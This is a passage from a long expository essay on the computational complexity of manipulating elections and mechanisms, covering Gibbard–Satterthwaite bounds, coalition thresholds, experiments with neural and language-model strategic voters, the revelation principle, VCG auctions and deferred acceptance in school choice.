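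The requirement that a rule treat all candidates alike looks harmless, but ties make it awkward. Suppose 25 of the 100 voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d, another 25 rank them b, c, d, a, another 25 c, d, a, b and the last 25 d, a, b, c. The candidates' positions are identical, so any rule that picks one winner must favour either a candidate or a voter. Most real rules favour a candidate, for example by breaking ties alphabetically. Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, dropped the requirement. Their bound for k candidates is

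ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ × n⁶⁷ × k¹⁶⁶),

where ε now measures the distance from the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate. For the same committee this comes to about 10⁻²⁸⁸. That is weaker than the original theorem, since 100 voters can rank four candidates in about 10¹³⁸ ways and Gibbard and Satterthwaite guarantee at least one manipulable case among them. Mossel and Rácz made no attempt to find the best constants. They wanted to prove that the bound falls only as a fixed power of the election's size.

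Friedgut and colleagues don't think that results of this kind make computational protection hopeless. Real ballots are not uniformly random, and for any voting rule one can describe an electorate in which nobody could manipulate, so no theorem can cover every pattern of votes. Perhaps, too, only a few voters in each election can find a lie that helps them. The first objection seems right. Random ballots probably exaggerate how often one voter matters, because they give every candidate the same expected support, which makes close finishes unusually common. Researchers can test how long it takes to find a manipulation when the votes are more realistic.

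### Walsh's experiments

Walsh (2010) ran experiments in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* partly because theorems about how the difficulty of manipulation grows with the size of an election don't show how hard it is in elections of ordinary size. He chose one rule that is NP-hard to manipulate only when votes have weights and one that is NP-hard to manipulate even without them.

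The first rule tested was the veto rule. In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, Walsh (2009) generated elections with three candidates and random weights, 10,000 for each setting, and varied the coalition's size from too small to matter to almost certain to win. He ran a standard partition algorithm that either finds a way to split the coalition's vetoes so that its candidate wins or proves that none exists. The algorithm needed very little search, even at the boundary between "almost never possible" and "almost always possible", where the hardest cases of many NP-hard problems lie.

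Hard cases are rare because they occupy a very narrow range. To elect a, the coalition must raise each rival's veto total above a's. If it has too little weight to close both gaps, it fails. If it has plenty to spare, it can succeed by dividing its vetoes roughly between the rivals. The exact split matters only when its weight barely exceeds the gaps. Suppose 20 members have random weights of up to a million. There are about half a million ways to divide them into two groups, and the best division typically brings the two totals within about 4 of each other. So the problem is hard only if the coalition's surplus is between zero and a few units, and the other voters' ballots can easily shift that surplus by millions.

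Walsh estimates that hard cases become rarer at least as fast as the time needed to solve them by brute force grows, so they add little even to the average running time. If that is correct, the veto rule is easy to manipulate in the stricter sense that Erdélyi and colleagues asked for. Walsh calls the argument heuristic, though his measurements are consistent with it.

He did produce hard cases by making the other voters agree. In a hung election, as he calls it, they all veto a and the coalition has exactly twice their weight, so a can win only if the coalition divides its weight equally between b and c. The search became much longer once the weights had about as many binary digits as the coalition had members. But adding a single voter with a random vote of similar weight made the problem easy again. The coalition with weights 5, 3, 2 and 2 shows why. It couldn't elect a against 5 vetoes,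 because no group of its members has a total weight of 6. If an outsider of weight 3 also votes, the answer is easy to find either way. If she vetoes b, the coalition can put 5 and 2 on c and the rest on b, and a wins with 5 vetoes against 7 and 8. If she vetoes a, each rival needs at least 9 vetoes, and a coalition with 12 can't supply 18.

Single transferable vote is the more important test because real elections use it. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, improved the elimination-round algorithm of Conitzer and colleagues, mainly by abandoning any line of search that eliminates the manipulator's candidate and stopping at the first success. These are the averages for random ballots, with as many voters as candidates:

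| Voters and candidates | Search steps, original algorithm | Search steps, improved algorithm | Time, improved algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 570 | 55 | 0.09 seconds |
| 64 | 14,676 | 963 | 3 seconds |
| 128 | 8,429,800 | 159,221 | 177 seconds |

The search for a manipulation in the largest of these elections took three minutes on a desktop computer with a Pentium 4 processor. In the worst case, where the number of steps grows by a factor of 1.62 with each candidate, it could have taken more than 10²⁶ steps. The longest searches were in elections with many voters and many candidates, where a single voter could very rarely manipulate the result.

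Walsh got similar results when he made voters' rankings resemble one another. He also sampled two sets of real ballots, one from 10 teams of scientists who ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and one from a faculty hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine. The NASA data had few ballots and options, so he had to duplicate them to build larger elections, which are therefore partly artificial. Almost every election he tried was easy. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) conjectures that one voter can always solve the problem easily when there are no more than about a hundred voters and candidates. Nobody has proved this, but the experiments leave little reason to think that NP-hardness would stop a voter with a computer and a copy of the other ballots.

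### Voters along a line

The hardness proofs also assume that any combination of ballots can occur. Political scientists often assume instead that preferences fall along a line, as in the tax-rate example, and call such preferences single-peaked. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) showed in *The Shield that Never Was* that many hardness results no longer hold when preferences are single-peaked.

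The proof for the veto rule is short. When three candidates stand on a line, every voter's least favourite is at one end, so nobody vetoes the middle candidate, who always wins or ties for first. A candidate at either end can tie only if nobody vetoes her, so the coalition only has to check whether anyone already has. The partition proof doesn't apply because it needs vetoes against all three candidates.

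Borda also becomes easy for weighted coalitions to manipulate when there are three candidates, but it stays NP-hard with four, and single transferable vote stays NP-hard with three or more. If each ballot rejects three candidates, manipulation is easy with four candidates, NP-hard with five and easy again with six. These results don't seem to follow a pattern that a designer could rely on.

These results require the manipulators' own ballots to fit the line too, but a manipulator can cast any ballot. Real electorates also contain voters who don't fit the line because they vote on something else, such as a candidate's religion or hairstyle. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011), in *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, call these voters mavericks and prove that a single one makes manipulating three-candidate Borda and veto NP-hard again.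 With five candidates, veto remains easy to manipulate with two mavericks and becomes NP-hard with three. These are only worst-case results, however. Manipulating single transferable vote is also NP-hard on a line, yet Walsh found it just as easy in practice there as elsewhere.

### Could the hardness assumption fail?

As of early December 2026, no one had proved whether NP-hard problems lack a fast general solution. This is the P versus NP question: is every problem whose solutions are quick to check also quick to solve? Most complexity theorists expect the answer to be no.

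A practical algorithm for NP-hard problems would remove the remaining protection against manipulation, including in the rare hung elections. A proof that no such algorithm exists would help a designer much less, because it would concern only the worst case, and Walsh's program would still need three minutes for an election with 128 candidates.

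## What still limits a voter who can compute anything?

A voter with unlimited computing power could instantly find her best ballot against any set of other ballots. But she would still have only one ballot, which rarely decides a large election, and she wouldn't know how everyone else will vote.

### How many votes it takes

Suppose 10,000 voters in a plurality election each choose between two front-runners, a and b, as if by tossing a coin. Their votes mostly cancel out, so the winner's lead is typically about the square root of the number of voters, here 100 votes. A small additional group whose favourite, c, has no chance can choose between a and b by abandoning c and voting as a bloc, whenever the lead is smaller than the group.

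| Size of the group | Chance that it can choose the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 300 | 99.7% |

With a million voters, the group would need 1,000 members for the same 68% chance, which is ten times as many people but a share of the electorate one-tenth as large.

*Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) proved that a threshold of this kind exists for all scoring rules, including Borda and veto, when the number of candidates is fixed and voters decide independently. Each coalition member can close the gap between two candidates by only a fixed number of points. The gap is a sum of many independent votes, so it rarely lands in a range much narrower than the square root of the number of voters. A coalition much smaller than that square root can therefore almost never change the winner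 of a large election.

The power of a larger coalition depends on how even the race is. If voters' preferences all follow the same distribution and two or more candidates tie for the highest expected score, a coalition well above the threshold can almost always elect any of those candidates, but only those. If one candidate has the highest expected score, the coalition is almost always powerless until it makes up a substantial share of the electorate. Suppose the 10,000 voters favour a by 52% to 48%. The expected lead is 400 votes, and a group of 100 can now choose the winner only about once in 700 elections. With a million voters, the expected lead is 40,000, so the group would need about 4% of the electorate. A manipulator can usually tell whether she has a chance from the number of her allies and the expected scores.

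Xia and Conitzer (2008) extended the threshold to almost every common rule, including single transferable vote, in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) found that near the threshold, a coalition's chances rise gradually with its size, as in the table above. They take this as a further sign that manipulation is easy to compute, because hard cases tend to cluster at abrupt boundaries.

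Their guarantees are loose for elections of ordinary size. For three candidates and completely random ballots, their formula guarantees a coalition a 90% chance of being able to elect anyone it likes once its membership reaches about 386 times the square root of the number of voters. With 10,000 voters, that is 38,600 members, more than the whole electorate, although a few hundred are enough in the two-way race above.

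Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, studied how often at least one group of voters of a given size could gain by misreporting its preferences. For random ballots and most common rules, this frequency is proportional to the group's size divided by the square root of the number of voters, until the group reaches the threshold. That is far higher than the minimum guaranteed by the general theorems on manipulable elections. For one manipulator among 10,000 voters, Xia's rate is about 1%, to within a constant factor, while the lower bound that Mossel and Rácz proved for almost any rule is less than 10⁻²⁶⁸.

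Xia also considered coalitions that want to elect the candidate with the lowest score, which are much less likely to succeed. They can't succeed under veto. Under any other scoring rule, their chance is the same ratio of coalition size to threshold size, raised to the power of the number of candidates minus one. With four candidates, a coalition a tenth of the threshold size has a chance on the order of one in a thousand, and doubling its size makes success eight times as likely.

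Xia's analysis also covers electorates less uniform than random ballots, in which an adversary chooses each voter's tendencies from a given set and chance then determines the actual votes. The analysis relies mainly on the assumption that every voter has some minimum probability of casting every possible ranking. Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, object that small shocks rarely reverse anyone's opinions completely. In a standard model of noisy rankings, each swap of two neighbouring candidates might halve a ranking's probability. Reversing a ranking of ten candidates takes 45 swaps, which would make the reversed ranking about 35 trillion times less likely than the original.

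Under such noise, Flanigan and colleagues found that plurality and Borda still become safe from small groups of manipulators reasonably quickly as the electorate grows. For veto and maximin, the number of voters needed for this safety can grow exponentially with the number of candidates. Under veto, for example, if two candidates are tied because nobody ranks either of them near the bottom, small changes of opinion will almost never produce a veto that breaks the tie, but a few manipulators can break it by vetoing one of them.

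### When one system advises many voters

In all these results, voters have to form a coalition. Recruiting 100 people, agreeing on a plan and keeping everyone to it takes effort, and this has probably protected elections more than the mathematics has. An AI system that advises voters, or fills in ballots for them, could already have a coalition in place. If it advises 1% of voters, that is 100 people in an electorate of 10,000, which is at the threshold. In an electorate of a million it is 10,000 people, which is ten times the threshold. The threshold grows only as the square root of the electorate, so any fixed share of voters eventually exceeds it, and in an even race a popular adviser gains influence as elections get larger.

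Shared advice also undermines the assumption that voters decide independently. To allow for correlated votes in general, Xia added a second adversary who sees the votes and may alter a fixed share of them. The worst-case chance that even one further voter could manipulate the election then no longer shrinks as the electorate grows, however small that share is. Applying this result to AI advisers is an inference, and a pessimistic one, because an adviser whose errors are correlated is not necessarily trying to produce a close result.

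A coalition also needs a common goal, which the clients of a popular adviser may not have. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) gives an example of what can go wrong. In a Borda election, 104 voters rank the candidates a, b, c, 98 rank them b, a, c, and 7 rank them c, b, a. If everyone votes honestly, b beats a by 307 points to 306, and c has only 14. One supporter of a can force a tie by ranking b last, and two can make a win. But if all 104 do this and all 98 supporters of b rank a last, c wins with 216 points against 208 for a and 203 for b, even though 202 of the 209 voters like c least.

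An adviser that advised each client separately could produce this result if it expected the other side to lie. It could avoid this by coordinating its clients, for instance by telling exactly two supporters of a to rank b last. But it would then be choosing the winner for clients who disagree, and those who prefer b would have good reason to look for another adviser.

### What neural networks learned from partial information

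So far the manipulator has known the other ballots. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (2025), Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit tested how much a single voter can gain from the kind of summary that a poll might provide. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to vote in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, under eight voting methods. The other voters were always honest. Each network received its voter's utility for every candidate and one of six summaries of the electorate's preferences:

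- how many voters rank each candidate first;
- the order of the candidates by that count;
- which candidate wins each head-to-head contest;
- the exact margin of each contest;
- the order of those margins from narrowest to widest;
- who would win if everyone voted honestly.

The network then assigned a probability to every possible ranking of the candidates, or 720 rankings when there were six candidates. Training rewarded it for giving high probability to rankings that turned out to be optimal, and in the test it cast the ranking with the highest probability. Holliday and colleagues measured the gain over honest voting as a share of the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates. A dishonest ballot that left the voter worse off than an honest one counted as a loss. For comparison, they calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot and always finds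 the best reply.

They generated the elections in three ways. In the first, each voter's utilities were random. In the second, voters' rankings varied around a common order. In the third, voters and candidates had positions on a plane, and voters preferred closer candidates.

Borda was easy to exploit. Even small networks made large gains when they knew only who beats whom head to head. Knowing the exact margins helped networks further, which makes sense because anyone can calculate the Borda scores from the margins.

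Minimax, another name for the maximin rule, and Split Cycle were the most resistant to manipulation overall. Split Cycle discards the narrowest defeat in each cycle (for example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a) and elects whoever is left undefeated. When voters had random utilities, or rankings that varied around a common order, large enough networks learned to gain a little by lying under both methods. When voters had positions on a plane, even the best networks couldn't gain by lying under either.

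Under instant runoff, or single transferable vote, the ideal manipulator did better than under some of the other methods, but the networks gained little from knowing head-to-head results or margins. Those gains were similar in absolute terms to the ones under Minimax and Split Cycle, but they were a smaller share of the available gain. The most useful information was who would win if everyone voted honestly, which gave the networks between 30% and 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, the same information was worth almost nothing or led to losses.

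Instant runoff probably resisted the networks because the right lie depends on the order of elimination, and most summaries don't reveal it. The 21-voter election described earlier can illustrate this. The last voter likes c best, then a, then b, and considers ranking b first and c second. Here are three possible electorates, in all of which the eight supporters of c rank a second:

| Ballots of the other 20 voters | Election 1 | Election 2 | Election 3 |
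|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| a, c, b | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| b, a, c | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| **Winner if she is honest** | a | a | a |
| **Winner if she ranks b first** | c | a | b |

The same lie elects her favourite in the first election, changes nothing in the second and elects her least favourite in the third. She can't tell the first from the second by knowing who wins each head-to-head contest, or the first from the third by knowing how many first places each candidate has. Knowing that candidate a would win if everyone voted honestly doesn't help either, because that is true in all three. Knowing the honest winner is still useful in general, since a voter whose least favourite is about to win can't make things worse by lying.

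A voter needs less information to manipulate a Borda election. A rough idea of who her favorite's strongest rival is gives her most of the information she needs, since she can usually just rank that rival last.

With more candidates, the ideal manipulator gained more and the networks fell further short of it. NP-hardness was again a poor guide to whether networks could manipulate a rule. Manipulating Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, but networks learned to profit from doing so in two of the three kinds of election.

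These experiments don't distinguish the effects of limited information from those of limited skill. The networks were simple and general-purpose, and a better strategist might get more out of the same summary. For instance, she could generate many electorates that fit what she knows and choose the ballot that does best on average. Holliday and colleagues note that this is practical when the summary ranks the candidates by first-place votes, but may require a huge number of samples when it gives exact margins. Unlimited computation would remove that difficulty, but she still wouldn't know which of the three elections in the table she was in.

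### A test for language-model voters

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests skill alone. It gives a language model the other voters' ballots, the voting rule, the tie-breaking order and a true ranking of the candidates, and asks it for a ballot. A program called an oracle then tries every ballot the model could have cast, which establishes whether any dishonest ballot would get a better result than an honest one, and which dishonest ballot is best.

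The test consists of 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates, under plurality, Borda, instant runoff, a version of Copeland's rule and approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like. A profitable lie exists in exactly half of the elections. The scoring separates several outcomes:

- **Discovery:** the model finds a lie that improves the result. A separate score records whether it found the best one.
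- **Near miss:** a profitable lie exists, but the model tells a different one that doesn't help.
- **False manipulation:** the model departs from its true ranking when no lie could help.
- **Invalid ballot:** the answer isn't a ballot the rule allows.

Each model would vote in every election under four prompts: a request for an honest vote, a request for the best possible result, a request for the ballot an expert in voting theory would cast, and a reminder that honest voting matters. Comparing the ballots would help distinguish a model that can't manipulate from one that won't.

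The paper reports baseline scores but none for language models. A random ballot improves the result for the voter in 22% of the elections where that is possible, ranging from 13% under Borda to 30% under instant runoff. In elections where no ballot can improve it, a random ballot counts as false manipulation 93% of the time. This figure overstates how strategic random voting is, because the test counts any departure from the voter's true ranking, including changes that have no effect, such as reordering the candidates below her favourite under plurality.

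High scores would be unsurprising, because there are few ballots to try and the oracle is a short program that a model able to write and run code could reproduce. The test is more informative about models that must answer without such tools. It also doesn't require the model to guess how others will vote.

### What better forecasts would change

No experiment described here measures how well an AI system can predict real votes, so what follows is inference. A perfect forecast would turn every voter into the ideal manipulator. Instant runoff would then lose more of its resistance to manipulation than Minimax or Split Cycle would, because more of that resistance came from the networks' limited information.

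Under plurality, a crude forecast gives a strategic voter most of the benefit of a precise one. A voter who abandons a hopeless candidate for the better of two front-runners needs to know only who the front-runners are, and she risks little if the race is not close. Holliday and colleagues found that, under plurality, knowing the order of the candidates was about as useful to their networks as knowing the exact counts. Better forecasts would matter more under rules where a lie can backfire, as ranking b first does in the third election above.

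A close race is hard to forecast precisely, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In the evenly matched election with 10,000 voters, a random poll of 1,000 people who all answered honestly would typically misjudge the lead by about 300 votes. Even a poll of half the electorate would typically be off by 100 votes, which is the size of the coalition that might want to use the poll. Knowing voters' past behaviour could reduce these errors, but not if many voters are undecided until the last moment.

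A widely used adviser would have better information than a poll provides, because its clients would tell it how they meant to vote. The more of the electorate it advised, the more it would know about the result and the more votes it could move, so weight and information would no longer be separate obstacles. If several advisers competed, each would have to predict ballots that depended on the others' predictions, the same problem the fugitive and the pursuer face at the bridges. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when every voter is strategic.

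## Can a designer safely rely on participants' limits?

Designers of voting rules relied on participants' limits because they had no acceptable truthful rule. In auctions and many other settings, designers can either write a truthful rule or write one that rewards lying and hope that participants are not good at lying. A standard argument in mechanism design holds that the second option gains them nothing.

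### The revelation principle

Suppose Anna and Ben are the only bidders for a painting in an auction where the winner pays their own bid, and each thinks the other's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each then does best to bid half their value, provided the other does the same. The organiser could instead ask both for their true values and enter half of each figure as that person's bid in the same auction. Anna then has no reason to lie. If her true value is 100 and she claims 90, the organiser will bid 45 for her, which she could have bid herself in the original auction, where 50 was the better bid.

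The general version is called the revelation principle. A truthful rule can achieve whatever another rule achieves when participants play an equilibrium, because the organiser can collect everyone's true preferences and play their equilibrium strategies for them. In the example, honesty is best only if Ben is honest too. But if the old rule gives each participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do, the new rule is fully strategy-proof. According to *A Revelation Principle* (1993), several economists found the principle more or less independently in the 1970s. It is the main reason the field has concentrated on truthful rules.

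The argument assumes that participants would otherwise have played the equilibrium. Under the truthful rule, the organiser copies skilled play, so the rule gives up any better result that unskilled play would have produced. Skilled play can be very demanding. *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* (Conitzer, 2006) gives the example of a haulier who may have to solve several NP-hard routing problems to bid well for delivery jobs.

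Honest reporting can be difficult too. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, study participants who must work out their own preferences before they can report them. Even a participant who knows her preferences may find them impractical to send in full, as *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out. In an auction of 30 items, for example, a bidder could have a different value for each of more than a billion packages.

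### A rule that gains when a participant fails

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, constructed a case in which a rule that rewards lying beats every truthful rule. Othman and Sandholm, in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, retell the case as a story about a company.

The company must choose a team of, say, 20 people from 100 employees. The manager may want one particular team, which would be worth 3 to her, or she may have no favourite. Either way, she gains 1 if no two members of the team are friends. The human resources director gains 2 if at least two members are friends, and has nothing to report. Every possible team is equally likely to be the manager's favourite, and having no favourite is as likely as favouring any one team. The company wants the highest total benefit, but it cannot use payments or choose at random.

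The best truthful rule gives the manager her favourite team if she names one. Refusing would reduce total benefit by at least 2, more than the company could recover elsewhere. If she has no favourite, the company would prefer a team with friends in it, for a total of 2, but then she would falsely name a team without friends as her favourite. To remove this incentive to lie, the company has to choose a team without friends, for a total of 1. Finding such a team is NP-hard, so the company may be unable to apply the rule.

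Now suppose the company still gives the manager any team she names, but chooses a team that includes two friends if she names none. This rule is easy to apply, since the company only has to find one pair of friends and fill the other 18 places with anyone. A manager with no favourite can gain by lying, but only if she can solve the hard problem herself. If she has no favourite and a team without friends exists, the results are:

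| | Manager | Director | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best truthful rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second rule, manager finds a team without friends | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second rule, manager fails to find one | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Even if the manager is a brilliant strategist, the company does no worse than under the best truthful rule, and it no longer has to solve the NP-hard problem. Good software would probably find her a team without friends among 100 employees, and the extra benefit would then disappear. That benefit also comes partly at the manager's expense, as she gets 0 instead of 1.

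Few real problems are likely to fit this pattern. Conitzer leaves open whether the result holds when the organiser can use payments, as most auctions do, or chance. Othman and Sandholm proved a more serious restriction on rules that match the best truthful rule when everyone plays perfectly and do strictly better whenever anyone fails to. Under such a rule, each participant can have at most one set of preferences that makes lying worthwhile.

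To see why, suppose a manager could have preferences A or B, and her best lie under each leads to a different outcome. If she has preferences A but tells B's lie by mistake, she doesn't gain, so the total can rise only if the outcome is better for everyone else. The same is true if she has preferences B but tells A's lie. But the first mistake replaces A's outcome with B's, and the second replaces B's with A's, so they can't both benefit everyone else.

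Othman and Sandholm also ruled out such designs in what they call the most common setting. In that setting, participants are in symmetrical positions, the rule does not depend on who is who, each participant has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, and the designer aims for the highest total benefit. It is therefore hard to design a rule that reliably gains from participants' failures.

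### Appeals instead of lies

A designer can also use participants' abilities to make up for the organiser's limits. Suppose an organiser sells many items at once and accepts bids on packages. In theory, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments make honesty the best strategy. They extend the second-price auction by charging each winner for the value the other bidders lose because that winner takes part, so a bidder gains only by raising the total value of the allocation. If the organiser always finds the best allocation, a bidder can't improve on it by lying. But finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so the organiser may have to use an algorithm that finds only a fairly good one.

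Nisan and Ronen (2007) showed in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that when a VCG auction uses an algorithm that falls short of the optimum, honesty usually stops being the best strategy. In their simplest example, a faulty algorithm gives a single item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Suppose Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, but Bob would then want to bid below Alice, and the cycle would continue. Less extreme shortcuts also cause problems. For auctions of packages, they proved that if such an algorithm is used and the payments still keep bidders honest, it must sometimes withhold an item from the only bidder who wants it.

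Suppose Dana values two items at $3 million together but only $1 million each. The organiser's algorithm sells each item to the highest single-item bidder, and considers bids for the pair only if one of the items has no single-item bid. Erik wants only the first item and values it at $1.5 million. If Dana is honest, Erik gets the first item and she gets the second for free, so she gains $1 million. If she claims that single items are worthless to her, she gets both, pays the $1.5 million that Erik loses and gains $1.5 million. The total value also rises, from $2.5 million to $3 million. But if Erik values his item at $2.5 million, the same lie gains her only $0.5 million and lowers the total value.

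Nisan and Ronen's second-chance mechanism lets Dana test the lie without misreporting her values. Each bidder submits their values together with an appeal, a program that takes everyone's reports and proposes different figures to feed into the algorithm. The organiser runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the figures from each appeal, then chooses the result with the highest total value according to the original reports. Dana can report her true values and submit an appeal that sets her single-item values to zero. She then gets both items when Erik's value is $1.5 million and only the second when it is $2.5 million, without needing to know which it is.

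This can give honesty a weaker guarantee than dominance, which would make it the best strategy whatever the others do. Nisan and Ronen call an action feasibly dominant if the bidder, when choosing it, knows of no situation in which another action would be better for her, though such situations may exist. Nisan and Ronen proved that honesty with a suitable appeal is feasibly dominant for a bidder who has studied only the organiser's algorithm and not the other bidders' appeals. The organiser must also allow enough computing time for her appeal to test the lies she would otherwise tell.

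Stronger computation mostly helps this mechanism. A bidder who can find better allocations has a reason to put them in her appeal, and without a time limit, submitting the best possible appeal would be a dominant strategy. But better prediction could harm it, because a bidder who can guess what the other appeals contain might find a false report that makes those appeals work better, and then honesty would no longer be her best choice.

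If everyone else is honest, such a lie benefits the bidder only if it raises the true total. If several bidders lie at once, each is responding to the others' false figures, and the result can be worse than if everyone had been honest and nobody had appealed. Nisan and Ronen suggest letting bidders appeal against one another's appeals, but had not tested even the basic mechanism when they published it.

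### Cooperation between players who cannot count

Some good outcomes exist only because participants are limited. Suppose two players play exactly three rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and both know there will be three. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

No rounds follow round three, so each player does better by betraying, whatever happened before. In round two, both know that they will betray in round three regardless, so cooperating now earns no reward later, and they betray again. The same reasoning applies to round one. They finish with 3 points each, when cooperating throughout would have given them 9 each. This argument, called backward induction, also works for a hundred rounds or a million. Betrayal in every round is the only equilibrium outcome, although people in experiments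 often cooperate.

The mathematician Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that a limit on memory can change this. He treated each strategy as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs only two states. Cooperating for 99 rounds and betraying in the hundredth takes 100 states, because when the opponent keeps cooperating, the machine needs a separate state to count each round.

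If both players have at least two states but fewer than 100, both playing tit-for-tat for 100 rounds is an equilibrium. Neither has enough states to count to the last round and betray only then. Betraying earlier gains 1 point but loses at least 2 in the next round, so neither player has a reason to do it.

Neyman's theorem also covers players who can count the rounds. For any whole number k and a large enough number of rounds T, the players can get within 1/k of the cooperative payoff per round in equilibrium, as long as both memory limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states. If a million rounds is enough for k = 3, for example, the limits could be anywhere from 100 to a billion billion states.

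Computers easily exceed this limit. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* notes that the restriction has no effect once the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a program can be in, so a program can play any strategy in a 100-round game if it has 100 bits, about 13 bytes, to record the opponent's moves. When both players have that much memory, the only equilibrium outcome is again betrayal in every round.

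Cooperation may remain possible even if only one player is limited. A later theorem in Neyman's survey restricts only the player with less memory, and long games still have equilibria close to full cooperation. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) showed that uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can also produce cooperation, so removing the memory limit would not necessarily end cooperation between people.

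### Two ways of relying on a limit

In both the company and the repeated game, the total can be higher when participants are limited. A designer can safely rely on the limit in the company, because the worst outcome without it is the same as under the best truthful rule, which is still acceptable. In the repeated game, players without the limit lose nearly everything they gained by cooperating, so the design works only as long as the limit lasts.

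A designer can find out which kind of design she has by working out what would happen if every participant had unlimited ability. The second-chance mechanism does well on this test if bidders use their ability to write appeals, and less well if they use it to predict one another's appeals. Hard-to-manipulate voting rules are riskier. Using one doesn't mean giving up a better truthful rule, as Othman and Sandholm point out, but widespread lying can still produce a terrible result, as in the Borda election with 209 voters.

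A designer also needs to check what happens when participants have only partial strategic ability. Othman and Sandholm stress that someone who can't find the best lie may tell a different lie instead of the truth. This does no harm in the company example, where every failed lie still produces a team with friends in it. In the pay-your-bid auction, a bad guess about a rival's bid can send the painting to the wrong person, so better strategists would improve the result.

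Some designers rely on participants' indifference to small gains rather than their inability to find them. They use approximately truthful rules, under which a participant can gain by lying, but so little that the designers expect nobody to bother. Conitzer warns that the benefits of such a rule may disappear completely if participants respond to these small incentives. A person might not spend an evening working out how to save 20 cents on a bid, but a bidding program could do it for every bid with very little computation.

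## Do truthful auctions and matching rules hold against any strategist?

Under a fully truthful rule, bidders can't gain from lying, even by the small amounts a bidding program could find, so a better strategist should do no harm. The proofs assume that each bidder acts alone and under one name, and that the sale's organiser follows the rules. AI agents may find some of these conditions easier to break than people do.

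### Why no bid beats the honest one

The argument for Anna's honest bid holds for any numbers. Let v be the item's value to a bidder and p the highest rival bid. If she wins a second-price auction, she gains v − p whatever she bid, so she wants to win exactly when p is below v. Bidding v achieves this. Bidding less can change the outcome only by losing her a profitable purchase, and bidding more only by making her buy at a loss.

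The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments introduced earlier can be written as a formula. Each bidder reports a value for every package she might receive, and the organiser picks the allocation x* with the highest total value. Bidder i then pays

pᵢ = max over x of Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*).

The first term is the most the other bidders could have had without her, and the second is what they actually get. After paying, she is left with the total value of x* minus the first term. Her report has no effect on the first term, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) identifies this as the property that makes VCG truthful. Her report can therefore affect only the total, which the organiser already maximises if she is honest.

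Suppose two items, A and B, are for sale. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and values it at 10. Bidder 2 wants only A and bidder 3 wants only B, and each values that item at 3. If all three bid honestly, bidder 1 wins both items, because his 10 is more than the others' combined 6. He pays 6, the value the others lose, and so gains 4. Bidder 2 can't do better by changing only her own bid. To win A she would have to bid more than 7, and she would then pay 10 − 3 = 7 for something worth 3 to her.

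Deferred acceptance does a similar job without money. When a city uses it to assign school places, each student ranks the schools and each school has a priority order for students. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Each student applies to her first choice.
2. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to the next school on her list. That school compares her with the students it is holding and may drop one of them.
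4. When no school rejects anyone, the provisional places become final.

Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one place each. Leo and Maya both like X best, and Maya's second choice is Y. Tom likes Y best, then X. X gives priority to Leo, then Maya, then Tom, while Y puts Maya ahead of Tom. In the first round, X holds Leo and rejects Maya, and Y holds Tom. Maya then applies to Y, which rejects Tom to hold her. Tom applies to X, is rejected and ends up at Z.

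Maya lost nothing by trying X first. Under the older Boston rule, schools accept students for good in each round, so Tom would already have taken Y and Maya would have got Z. She could have avoided this by falsely ranking Y first. Under deferred acceptance, such a lie never helps a student. Alvin Roth's full proof in 1982 also shows that students can't gain by lying to set off a chain of rejections among other students. The matching is stable, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got.

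### Are machines the bidders that the theory assumed?

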